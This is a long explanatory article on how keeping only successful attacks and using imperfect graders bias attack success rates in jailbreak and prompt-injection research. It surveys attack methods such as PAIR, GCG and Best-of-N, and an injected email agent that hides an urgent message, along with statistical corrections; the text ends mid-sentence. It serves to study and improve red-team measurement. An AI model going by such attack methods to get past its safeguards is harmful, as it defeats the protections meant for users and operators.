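# Selecting for Successful Attacks in Jailbreak Research: How It Biases Results and How to Correct for It

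## How jailbreak tests work and where successful attacks are selected

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model produce output that its rules forbid. Most of the models studied are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which generate text in reply to a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or weapons, and jailbreak researchers measure how often an attacker can get an answer anyway. Many research teams then keep only the attacks that worked and use them to test defences, detectors and other models. Percentages measured on this success-filtered set can differ a good deal from those measured on all the attacks the team tried.

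*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the basic measurement. The researchers put 264 harmful requests to eight downloadable models, first unchanged and then rewritten by eleven attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one, perhaps because they recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused for that reason alone.

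Prompt injection is a related problem in which an attacker plants instructions in what a model reads, to make it act against its operator or user. The attacker can do this directly or, in indirect prompt injection, through a document or web page. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested the indirect form on agents, which are models that use software tools on a user's behalf. In one scenario, an assistant sorting a user's email marks an urgent message as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user is usually the person who writes a jailbreak, but is the victim of an indirect injection. Researchers test for both in much the same way, and the same selection problem arises.

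### Defences, graders and success rates

Safety training changes the model so that it refuses harmful requests, while filters outside the model inspect the prompt or the response. For example, a perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability, which catches attacks containing strings of gibberish.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt to estimate whether the request is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that the best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on full language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because the monitored model has already done most of the computing. Accuracy improved further when a language model classified the cases where the probe was uncertain, which were about 8% of the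 total. Google now runs probes in Gemini.

To test these attacks at scale, researchers need a grader, a program or model that classifies each attack as a success or failure. Many papers call it a judge. Simple graders search for stock refusal phrases and count any response without one as a success. Others are language models given written grading instructions.

The grader's verdicts are used to calculate the attack success rate (ASR), the field's standard metric, which has two common definitions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of harmful requests for which the grader judges at least one response a success. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, where an attempt is one attack input run once against one model. If a team tries 20 attacks on each of ten requests and exactly one attack works on each request, the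 ASR is 100% over requests and 5% over attempts.

### One request from start to finish

JailbreakBench is a public collection of jailbreaks and their results. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample record. The harmful request asks for a phishing email. The attack method, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request and revise it after each response. The target is Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. PAIR sent it 30 queries and needed 5 to reach a jailbreak, and the grader marked the response as a success.

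The record stores the request, its category, one prompt, one response, some counts and the verdict. It stores only the number of other queries, not their text. A researcher who has built a new filter can download that prompt, send it to Vicuna with the filter in place, and see whether it still works.

Failed attacks can drop out at six points in this process: the choice of requests, the choice of attack methods, the attackers' decisions about what to submit, the grader's verdict, the curation of the dataset, and the reuse of the published file.

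The 264 requests in the MLCommons benchmark were selected from about 12,000. Maple and colleagues ran all of them, without any attack, against twelve models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They ranked the remaining requests by how many models had answered safely and took the top 75 in each of eleven hazard categories. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category. This rule makes sense because a request that no model answers unsafely may not be hazardous, and one that most models answer unsafely leaves a jailbreak little room to increase unsafe responses. But the rule selects requests by how models responded to them, so the 18.65% rate applies to requests near the edge of what models refuse and can't be assumed to hold for the other 11,700. Maple and colleagues publish their rule, but other papers are less clear about their selection. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations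 Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found papers that had cut larger sets down to 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, in many cases explaining the choice poorly or not at all.

The choice of attack methods can matter even more. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports results for 30 attacks on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The mean ASR on a standard list of harmful requests was 9.13%. Fifteen attacks never worked, five reached 20% or more, and the best reached 82%. Leaving out the fifteen that never worked would raise the mean to 18.3%, and keeping only the five strongest would raise it to somewhere between 39% and 55%.

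Researchers also select among an attack's settings, which most attacks have. Maple and colleagues tried a range of settings on about 15 spare requests and three models, and kept the ones with the highest ASR. They excluded models used to build the attacks from the test, since an attack tuned on a model puts that model at a disadvantage. One was still included, and they warn that its measured loss of safety may be too large. Picking the best setting can also hide weaknesses. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual headline ASR as an attacker's best case under one configuration, and reports that other configurations of the same attack succeeded on requests where the best one failed.

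Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models through a web page, read each response, and decided whether to submit it for grading. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. Most of the unsubmitted chats probably failed, since contestants were competing for a share of $40,000 and had good reason to submit any success, but no grader checked them. The organisers then built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks drawn only from the successes.

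Judging whether an attack succeeded is itself an imprecise form of selection. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. A grader that looks for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, while a language model with stricter marking instructions counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers also read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Two teams that filtered the same responses with these two graders would keep very different sets. Re-grading the successes only partly helps, because it can remove entries but cannot restore successes that the first grader missed. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports re-grading responses that public datasets had labelled as successes. The new grader rejected a substantial fraction, though it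 accepted all 77 in one dataset, JailbreakQR.

Dataset curators sometimes remove failed attacks on purpose. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a dataset that began with 660 attack prompts and GPT-4o mini's responses to them. The curators removed responses containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", because almost any grader classifies those correctly, and labelled 330 of the rest. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that 73 of the 330, or 22%, are successes. If the 330 are all the responses that remained, and if the removed refusals were all failures, the success rate among the original 660 was 11%. This selection is defensible in a dataset for comparing graders on hard cases, but using the dataset to estimate how often these attacks succeed against GPT-4o mini could overstate the rate by a factor of two.

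Reused attacks are run on a second model, or on the same model with something added. The source model is the one on which someone found or selected an attack, and the target model is the one on which it is later run. Chao and colleagues tested filters by taking the prompts that each attack had found on an unprotected model and replaying them against the same model with a filter in front. They warn that such a test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, because an attacker who knows about the filter can start from the old prompts and adjust them. A file of reused attacks also reflects every earlier selection, and a new user may not know about any of them.

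### Why researchers filter

Finding attacks takes a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of characters, takes 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request at its default settings. Replaying a stored attack takes one response and one verdict, so a laboratory with little computing power may be able to run the experiment only by reusing attacks.

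Researchers look for strong attacks because they can learn little about a good defence from attacks that any model would refuse. Some attacks also fail because the prompt is no longer harmful. When Kramár and colleagues had a model disguise harmful requests inside longer prompts, the rewriting could turn a malicious prompt into a benign one, which a detector ought to let through. They therefore used a grader to check that the response was harmful. For a different test set in the same paper, they applied a list of known jailbreaks to every harmful request, whether or not the jailbreak would have worked.

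Selecting for successful attacks is fine when the aim is to find and repair weaknesses, but it causes problems when someone uses those attacks to calculate a success rate. Nguyen and colleagues note that a successful example demonstrates a vulnerability without establishing how consistently the attack succeeds.

### Different questions, different denominators

A conditional probability is the probability of one event among only those cases in which another event has happened. Write P(blocked) for the share of all attempts that a defence stops, and P(blocked | succeeded earlier) for the share it stops among attempts that had beaten the undefended model. By definition,

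P(blocked | succeeded earlier) = P(blocked and succeeded earlier) / P(succeeded earlier).

This equals P(blocked) only if the defence stops former successes and former failures at the same rate. There is seldom a reason to expect that. A clumsy attack may fail against the model and also be easy for a filter to spot. Take 1,000 attempts, 100 of them successful against the undefended model, and run them all through a new filter (the numbers are invented):

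| Result on the undefended model | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Failed | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| All attempts | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often do attempts beat the undefended model? | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| What share of all attempts does the filter stop? | 870 / 1,000 | 87% |
| What share of the attempts that used to work does it stop? | 60 / 100 | 60% |
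| What share of all attempts had worked and now get through? | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Of the attempts that get through, what share had worked? | 40 / 130 | 31% |

A success-filtered set keeps only the row of 100, so it yields only the 60%. The filtered score can also be the higher one. A filter that blocked 90 of the successes and 450 of the failures would score 90% on the filtered set and 54% on the full one. Neither set contains ordinary requests, so neither shows how often the filter stops ordinary users.

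Some calculations require the filtered figure. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) defines a measure of attacks that both succeed and escape a detector as ASR × (1 − TPR), where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. With the TPR on successful attacks, the invented numbers give 10% × (1 − 0.60) = 4%, which matches the table. With the TPR on all attempts, they give 10% × (1 − 0.87) = 1.3%, about a third of the true figure. Using the TPR on all attempts gives the correct result only when success and detection are independent.

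### The estimate and the quantity behind it

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) borrows from statistics the distinction between an estimate, which is the number a study computes, and an estimand, which is the quantity in the wider world that researchers want to know. It draws a parallel with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on standard care are alive after three years. Those figures describe the trial's participants, but a doctor wants to know how future patients will fare. If one of the figures covered only two years, the comparison would be invalid however many participants the trial had.

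For jailbreaks they pin down the estimand with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion, *s*, which fixes exactly which responses count as undesirable for a given request;
- a goal distribution, *D*, which fixes what harmful requests attackers bring and in what proportions;
- conditions, *C*, which cover what the attackers know, what they may do and what resources they have.

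The attack success probability is then the chance that a request drawn from *D* and attacked under *C* produces a response that meets *s*. A real study has to substitute a finite list of requests for *D* and a grader for *s*. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are comparable if their estimands are worth comparing and each ASR validly measures its own estimand.

Contestants in the prompt-injection competition could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as real-world frequencies.

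Selecting only successful attacks changes what a test estimates. In the invented example, the filter stops 87% of all attempts, but testing it on the set of successful attacks gives an estimate of 60%. More data would make the 60% more precise but would not close the gap. For a defender whose threat model is an attacker with a list of prompts already known to work, however, 60% is the right figure and 87% would overstate the filter's protection. In either case, the grader determines which attempts count as the 100 successes, so its mistakes affect the set before any defence is tested.

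## How grader errors decide which attacks count as successes

A grader can mark a failed attempt as a success or miss a real success. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures it marks as successes. Whether an attempt really succeeded depends on the criterion the researchers intended, and the best available check is usually the judgment of careful human readers.

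### The error formula

Suppose a team makes 2,000 attempts, of which 100 (5%) truly succeed. Its grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, so it grades about 95% of the attempts correctly. It labels 90 of the 100 real successes and 95 of the 1,900 failures as successes. The team therefore counts 185 successes and reports an ASR over attempts of 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate. If it saves those 185 attacks for later use, only 90 of them, about 49%, actually worked.

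With *a* for the true success rate, the general formula is

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The share of marked attempts that are real is the grader's precision:

precision = TPR × a / (TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the first formula for one-shot success, meaning success on a single attempt, when one TPR and one FPR hold for all the outputs. Precision depends on *a* as well as on the grader, so the same grader can produce a clean set from one experiment and a mostly false one from another:

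| True success rate | Expected ASR | Precision of the filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

(TPR 90% and FPR 5% throughout.)

This grader overstates the success rate when the true rate is below a third and understates it when the true rate is higher. It also shrinks differences between attacks. An attack that works 5% of the time succeeds five times as often as one that works 1% of the time, but its measured ASR is only 1.6 times as high. An attack that never works still gets an ASR of 5%. Filtered sets are therefore least accurate when the attacks are weak or the model is well defended.

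### When errors differ between models

A grader can distort a comparison between two systems even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems, A and B, that attackers truly break half the time, and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The expected ASR is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. The formula gives these values if the grader has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A's outputs, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on B's. Most of the grader's errors on A are missed successes, while most of its errors on B are failed attacks counted as successes. A reader would wrongly conclude that B is less safe, and a larger sample would make that conclusion look more certain.

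Chouldechova and colleagues also collect real cases. One team found that its two graders often marked a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, though they rarely made that mistake with other models. Another team's grader marked responses as harmful when they contained only a special symbol, such as the one that signals the end of a text. Attacks that append gibberish may produce more confused responses like these, and so more false successes, than attacks in plain language.

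### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for *a* gives

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the team above, the formula gives (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%, which is the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

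Researchers usually have to estimate the two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a calibration set of human-labelled outputs and provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate. The calibration set must include outputs that the grader did not mark as successes, because labelling only the marked ones reveals the grader's precision but not its TPR or FPR.

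The correction also requires a grader that labels real successes as successes more often than it labels failures as successes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as TPR > FPR, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the gap between the two rates is small. A one-point error in the measured ASR changes the corrected rate by 1.2 points when the gap is 85 percentage points, and by 10 points when the gap is 10.

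*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an automated grader found no defects in a batch of conversations in which AI agents carried out transactions for customers, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The method fails completely here because the formula turns an observed rate of zero into an estimate of zero or less, whatever error rates one assumes.

Even a good correction fixes only the success rate. The team could use it to estimate that about 100 of its 2,000 attempts had worked, but not to identify which 95 of the 185 saved attacks were false successes.

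### False successes under repeated sampling

Many attacks try the same request again and again and count it as broken if any one attempt succeeds. Under this best-of-K rule, where K is the number of attempts, small error rates add up. Take a model that gives 100 harmless responses to a request, and a grader with an FPR of 1%. If the grader's errors are independent, the chance that it marks at least one response as a success is

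1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

With 10 responses the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%.

The assumption that grader errors are independent fits some attacks better than others. If the model returned the same refusal 100 times and the grader always gave the same verdict on the same text, the chance of wrongly counting a success would stay at 1%. Attacks that change the prompt a little each time produce more varied responses, which give the grader more separate opportunities to make a mistake.

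Real successes accumulate too, but false ones can far outnumber them. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of truly succeeding, and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. After 100 independent attempts, the attack has truly succeeded on about 10% of requests, but the reported best-of-100 ASR is about 67%. An attack that stops at the first response the grader marks as a success also saves that response as evidence, so the published set includes the false successes.

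### Empty jailbreaks

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early account of the problem. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They called cases where the model doesn't refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful "empty jailbreaks". A grader that checks only for refusals counts all of them as successes.

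In one study, five paid raters scored 1,361 responses from four models attacked with 17 jailbreak methods. Each response's human score was the median rating, from 0 to 1. An automated grader's bias was its average score minus the human average. Searching for refusal phrases had a bias of +0.484, and GPT-4 with a widely used set of grading instructions had a bias of +0.208. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks text for harmful content, scored responses too low on average, with a bias of −0.161. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rank correlation between the refusal-phrase search's ordering of the methods and the human ordering was −0.394, so the attacks it scored highest tended to be ones that people rated low.

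Souly and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks damage the model's ability to answer. They ran 37 methods on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse, so any difference between methods had to come from the quality of the answers. The methods best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They saw the same pattern when they applied the methods to 171 harmless exam questions and gave GPT-4o the resulting prompts. A refusal-based grader is therefore likely to have its highest false positive rate on the attacks that suppress refusals best, which makes those attacks look stronger than they are.

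Their own grader, also called StrongREJECT, scores a refusal as zero and any other response as the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. They released one version that prompts a large language model and another that runs on a small model trained to imitate the first. The small version had a bias of only −0.023 against the human ratings. However, the researchers had added Dolphin to get enough harmful responses in the sample, because few of the attacks had worked on the first three models. A grader that does well on such a sample can still have low precision in an experiment where real successes are rare.

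### Comparing graders on the same outputs

Three studies from 2026 each ran several graders on the same human-labelled responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six graders on JailbreakQR, which has 400 labelled responses, and on the set of 330 GPT-4o mini responses from which the curators had removed obvious refusals. Five of the six graders rely on a general-purpose language model, and the study used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from the grading method.

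JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate grader on both sets. Its accuracy was 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on the other set, with FPRs of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%. The JailbreakBench grader, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the 330 responses. Only 73 of those responses are successes, so a program that labeled every response a failure would be 78% accurate.

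The published percentages imply that the JailbreakBench grader marked 85 of the 330 responses as successes, 55 of them correctly, and that JADES marked 77, 67 of them correctly. Their ASRs, 26% and 23%, are close to the true rate of 22%. But 35% of the successes marked by the JailbreakBench grader would be false, compared with 13% for JADES. The JADES and JailMeter teams each built one of the two datasets, and a team's idea of success may have shaped both its grader and its data. JADES's lead on the JailMeter team's data is therefore the more persuasive result.

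Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 responses from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that comes with its own trained classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority called about 270 of them (45%) harmful. Gao ran the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models with grading instructions. The last two columns follow from the published precision and TPR:

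| Grader | Precision | TPR | ASR it would report | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

The same 596 responses could thus support an ASR of 3% or of 53%. Gao recommends reporting the ASR multiplied by the grader's precision, and notes that this does not help when a grader misses many successes. The definitions explain why. Multiplying the ASR over attempts by precision gives the share of attempts that are both real and marked:

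ASR × precision = TPR × a.

The product equals the true rate only when the TPR is 100%. The HarmBench classifier's TPR is nearly that high here, so its corrected rate of 44% is close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the correction moves the estimate from 3.0% to 2.7%, further from the true rate. The full inverse formula would work in principle, but this grader's TPR and FPR are so close that marking one more response as a success would change the estimate by about three points. The comparison provides little evidence about stronger graders, because Gao used small models and did not tune their instructions. It also favours the HarmBench classifier, because HarmBench's developers built the dataset to validate that classifier.

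Real successes were much rarer in the study by Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?* They ran GCG, the gradient-based attack, on two older Llama models with 520 harmful requests. One researcher labelled all 1,040 responses and found 48 successes, or 4.6%. The table shows six of their eight graders:

| Grader | Marked as success | Of these, real | Missed | Accuracy |
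|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes/no verdict, stated criteria | 47 | 39 | 9 | 98.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 65 | 45 | 3 | 97.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 48 | 32 | 16 | 96.9% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 7 | 96.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 35 | 92.3% |

Accuracy is almost uninformative here, since calling every response a failure would score 95.4%. An accurate ASR doesn't guarantee a good set of saved attacks either. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale marked 48 responses as successes, which is the true number, so its ASR is exactly right. But a third of those 48 were actually failures, and it missed a third of the real successes. These errors cancel in the ASR, but a file of saved attacks would still include the false successes and lack the missed ones.

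All eight graders rejected 918 of the responses and all eight accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 real successes. So for most real successes, inclusion in a filtered set depends on which grader is used.

Wan and colleagues also found a real case like the example of systems A and B. By the human labels, GCG succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, though that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look less safe. It counted 34 harmless Llama 3 responses as successes, and 32 of them were refusals, many of them of requests about bombs or other weapons.

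Error rates measured in one study may be useless in another. The HarmBench classifier had a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 16% on Gao's responses, but 56% and 0.6% on those of Wan and colleagues. Correcting the second study's ASR of 3.2% with the first study's error rates would give an estimated true success rate of −16%. The two studies used different attacks and human criteria, and in the GCG study only one person labelled the responses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that even on the same dataset, changing the style of the responses could raise a grader's miss rate by as much as 0.24. A calibration set needs to come from the same models, attacks and requests as the ASR it corrects.

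### A Coin Flip for Safety

The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026), which concludes that graders perform only slightly better than chance on the outputs of real attacks. The study collected 6,642 human labels, about five times as many as the StrongREJECT study.

They drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 test requests at random and used four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They chose five attacks that differ in how much they depend on a grader. Two were GCG and PAIR, and the other three were:

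- Direct prompting sends the plain request, here many times over.
- GCG-REINFORCE adds a grader's verdicts to GCG's search, so it can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.
- Best-of-N makes small random changes to the characters of the request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the output that a grader scores as most harmful.

The small version of StrongREJECT scored every output, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves. Labellers they hired, who first had to pass a short test, labelled the other 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and outputs labelled 3 or higher counted as harmful. An output that attempted to comply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' verdicts and agreed with 95% of them.

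The labellers called 1,437 outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper reports these as 78% and 22%, but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The counts appear to be right, because the paper also says that fewer outputs received higher harm ratings. StrongREJECT's precision in this sample was therefore only 22%.

That figure doesn't necessarily mean the grader is bad. Even a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 22% if only about 0.3% of all outputs were truly harmful, which is quite possible in an experiment that makes thousands of attempts per request.

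Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on these outputs. They first cut the data to 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each model-attack pair, so that guessing would score 50%. The paper reports the graders' average accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma.

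Changing a grader's threshold did not help. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a grader scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Random scoring would give 0.5. Averaging the graders' scores did not help either, and for some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

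Correction lowered Best-of-N's ASR the most. In one comparison, which counted a request as broken if the grader marked any output as a success, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks. After the researchers multiplied each ASR by the grader's precision for that attack, it had the lowest. This is expected, because an attack that samples thousands of outputs has thousands of chances to trigger a false positive.

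The multiplication suits an attack that stops at the first output the grader marks as a success. If the attack continues until it has ten marked outputs, the chance that at least one is a real success rises from 22% to 92%, assuming a precision of 22% and independent errors. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several marked outputs per request. This works less well when a grader makes the same mistake on every output for a request, and their finding of unanimous wrong answers suggests that this can happen.

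### What labels on flagged outputs can measure

Schwinn and colleagues labelled only the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. They explain that most attempts fail, and with up to 10,000 attempts per request, labelling the rest would have used up the budget on outputs that graders and people agree are harmless. This is an efficient way to find false positives. Medical researchers use the term partial verification when only some patients, often those with a positive first test, get the definitive test, and this practice distorts estimates of accuracy.

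The distortion can be large. Take 20,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and two graders, each with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Each is right about 95% of the time. Suppose that 90% of the first grader's false positives are also false positives for the second, because the same misleading outputs trip both. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders flag | 846 | 855 |
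| Only the first flags | 54 | 95 |
| Only the second flags | 54 | 95 |
| Neither flags | 46 | 17,955 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 |

Suppose people label only the 1,850 outputs that the first grader flagged and use those labels to test the second grader. It flags 846 of the 900 harmful outputs (94%) but correctly rejects only 95 of the 950 harmless ones (10%), so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, is 52%. Its balanced accuracy over all 20,000 outputs is 92.5%, because the full set includes the 18,050 harmless outputs that the first grader rejected, and the second grader correctly rejects more than 99% of those.

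A grader can therefore have high accuracy overall but close to chance accuracy on the outputs it flags. Balancing the sample, as Schwinn and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem, because every output in the harmless half is still one that a grader had already wrongly flagged as harmful.

Their data support the assumption of shared errors. JudgeStressTest is a set of 971 outputs that at most one of the four graders classified correctly. While building it, they checked how each grader did on the outputs that the other three all got wrong. Three graders scored 51% to 59% overall but 17% to 30% on those outputs.

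Studies that also labelled unflagged outputs give a better picture of grader accuracy. On the 1,040 GCG responses, which all had human labels, Llama Guard 3 had a balanced accuracy of 96% and the HarmBench classifier had 78%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) took outputs from every experiment that supported its claims, and two people labelled them without knowing the grader's verdict. Llama Guard 3's labels matched theirs on 94.8% of 97 outputs, and all five errors were false positives. The models and attacks differ from those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so these figures don't refute that paper, but they are a reason not to read its title as a claim about graders in general.

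The near-chance result does matter, though, for a researcher who inherits a set of attacks that one grader marked as successful and might try to clean it with a second grader. In the invented example, keeping only the outputs that both graders flag raises precision from 48.6% to 49.7% and discards 54 real successes. Schwinn and colleagues' findings suggest that re-grading StrongREJECT's successes with any of the four graders they tested would not help much more.

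Labeling only flagged outputs also leaves missed successes uncounted. As with Gao's correction, the corrected ASR in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is an estimate of TPR × a. For one-shot success, this is a lower limit on the true rate, and the gap depends on StrongREJECT's miss rate, which nobody measured in this experiment. The corrected ranking of attacks could also be wrong, even after a perfect correction for false positives, if StrongREJECT missed half of one attack's real successes and few of another's.

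*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) shows a safer way to filter responses before people label them. The researchers first compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on automated attacks and found that it missed none of the harmful responses. They then used it to decide which responses people should review. When they repeated the check on multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, GPT-4o missed some, so a miss rate measured on one kind of attack may not hold for another. By labelling even a small random sample of the outputs StrongREJECT did not flag, Schwinn and colleagues could have estimated how many harmful ones it missed.

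Human ratings of harm did not rise as the attacks went through more rounds of optimisation, and the researchers took this as evidence that optimisation targets refusal without making the content more harmful. In an appendix, they acknowledge that selecting outputs with StrongREJECT probably removed many refusals, which would explain why the ratings were already fairly high at the start. Even if further optimisation turned more refusals into answers, the ratings could stay flat because the filter had removed the refusals.

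To make future tests more reliable, Schwinn and colleagues released ReliableBench, the 41 of their 100 requests on which the four graders were most accurate, with an average accuracy of 70%. But they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure this accuracy, so some of the gain must be luck. If all 100 requests were equally hard to grade, with a true accuracy of 57% and about 27 labelled outputs each, the best 41 would still average between 61% and 66%, depending on how much the graders' errors overlapped. Fresh labels on the same 41 requests would show how much of the improvement is real. In any case, an ASR measured on ReliableBench would apply only to requests that these graders handle well, and a model may be vulnerable to other requests.

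## Why a recorded success often fails when it is repeated

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely.

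An attack's success probability on a given model, *p*, is the share of attempts that would succeed if someone ran the attack unchanged a very large number of times. One recorded success shows that *p* is above zero, provided the grader was right, but the attack could work nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

At temperature 0, *p* should be either 0 or 1. Beyer and colleagues report that most jailbreak studies generate responses at this setting, although real chatbots normally sample, so an attack that always works in the study may work only sometimes in use. Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical responses. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature 0. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

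### The replay rate after one success

The replay rate is the share of recorded successes that succeed again when someone reruns them unchanged on the same undefended model. Suppose a team runs many attacks once each and saves the ones that succeed. An attack with success probability *p* has a chance *p* of entering the file. Its chance of entering the file and then succeeding again is *p* × *p*, if the two runs are independent. Averaging over all the attacks the team tried gives

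replay rate = E[p²] / E[p],

where E stands for the average. Take 1,000 attacks, half with *p* = 0.1 and half with *p* = 0.5 (invented numbers, with expected counts):

| Attacks | Tried | Succeed the first time | Succeed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (p = 0.1) | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Strong (p = 0.5) | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 130 |

The average success rate is 30%, and the replay rate is 130 / 300, or 43%. If the team now installs a defence that does nothing and reruns the 300 saved attacks, 170 will fail. If the test counts every failed rerun as a block, the defence will seem to block 57% of attacks that were known to work. If the defence is a filter and the test records only whether the filter flagged the prompt, chance failures of the attack don't add to its score.

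Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When researchers select cases for a high score and the score depends partly on luck, the cases will on average score lower the next time, because the luck doesn't carry over. Rearranging the formula shows how far the replay rate stays above the average:

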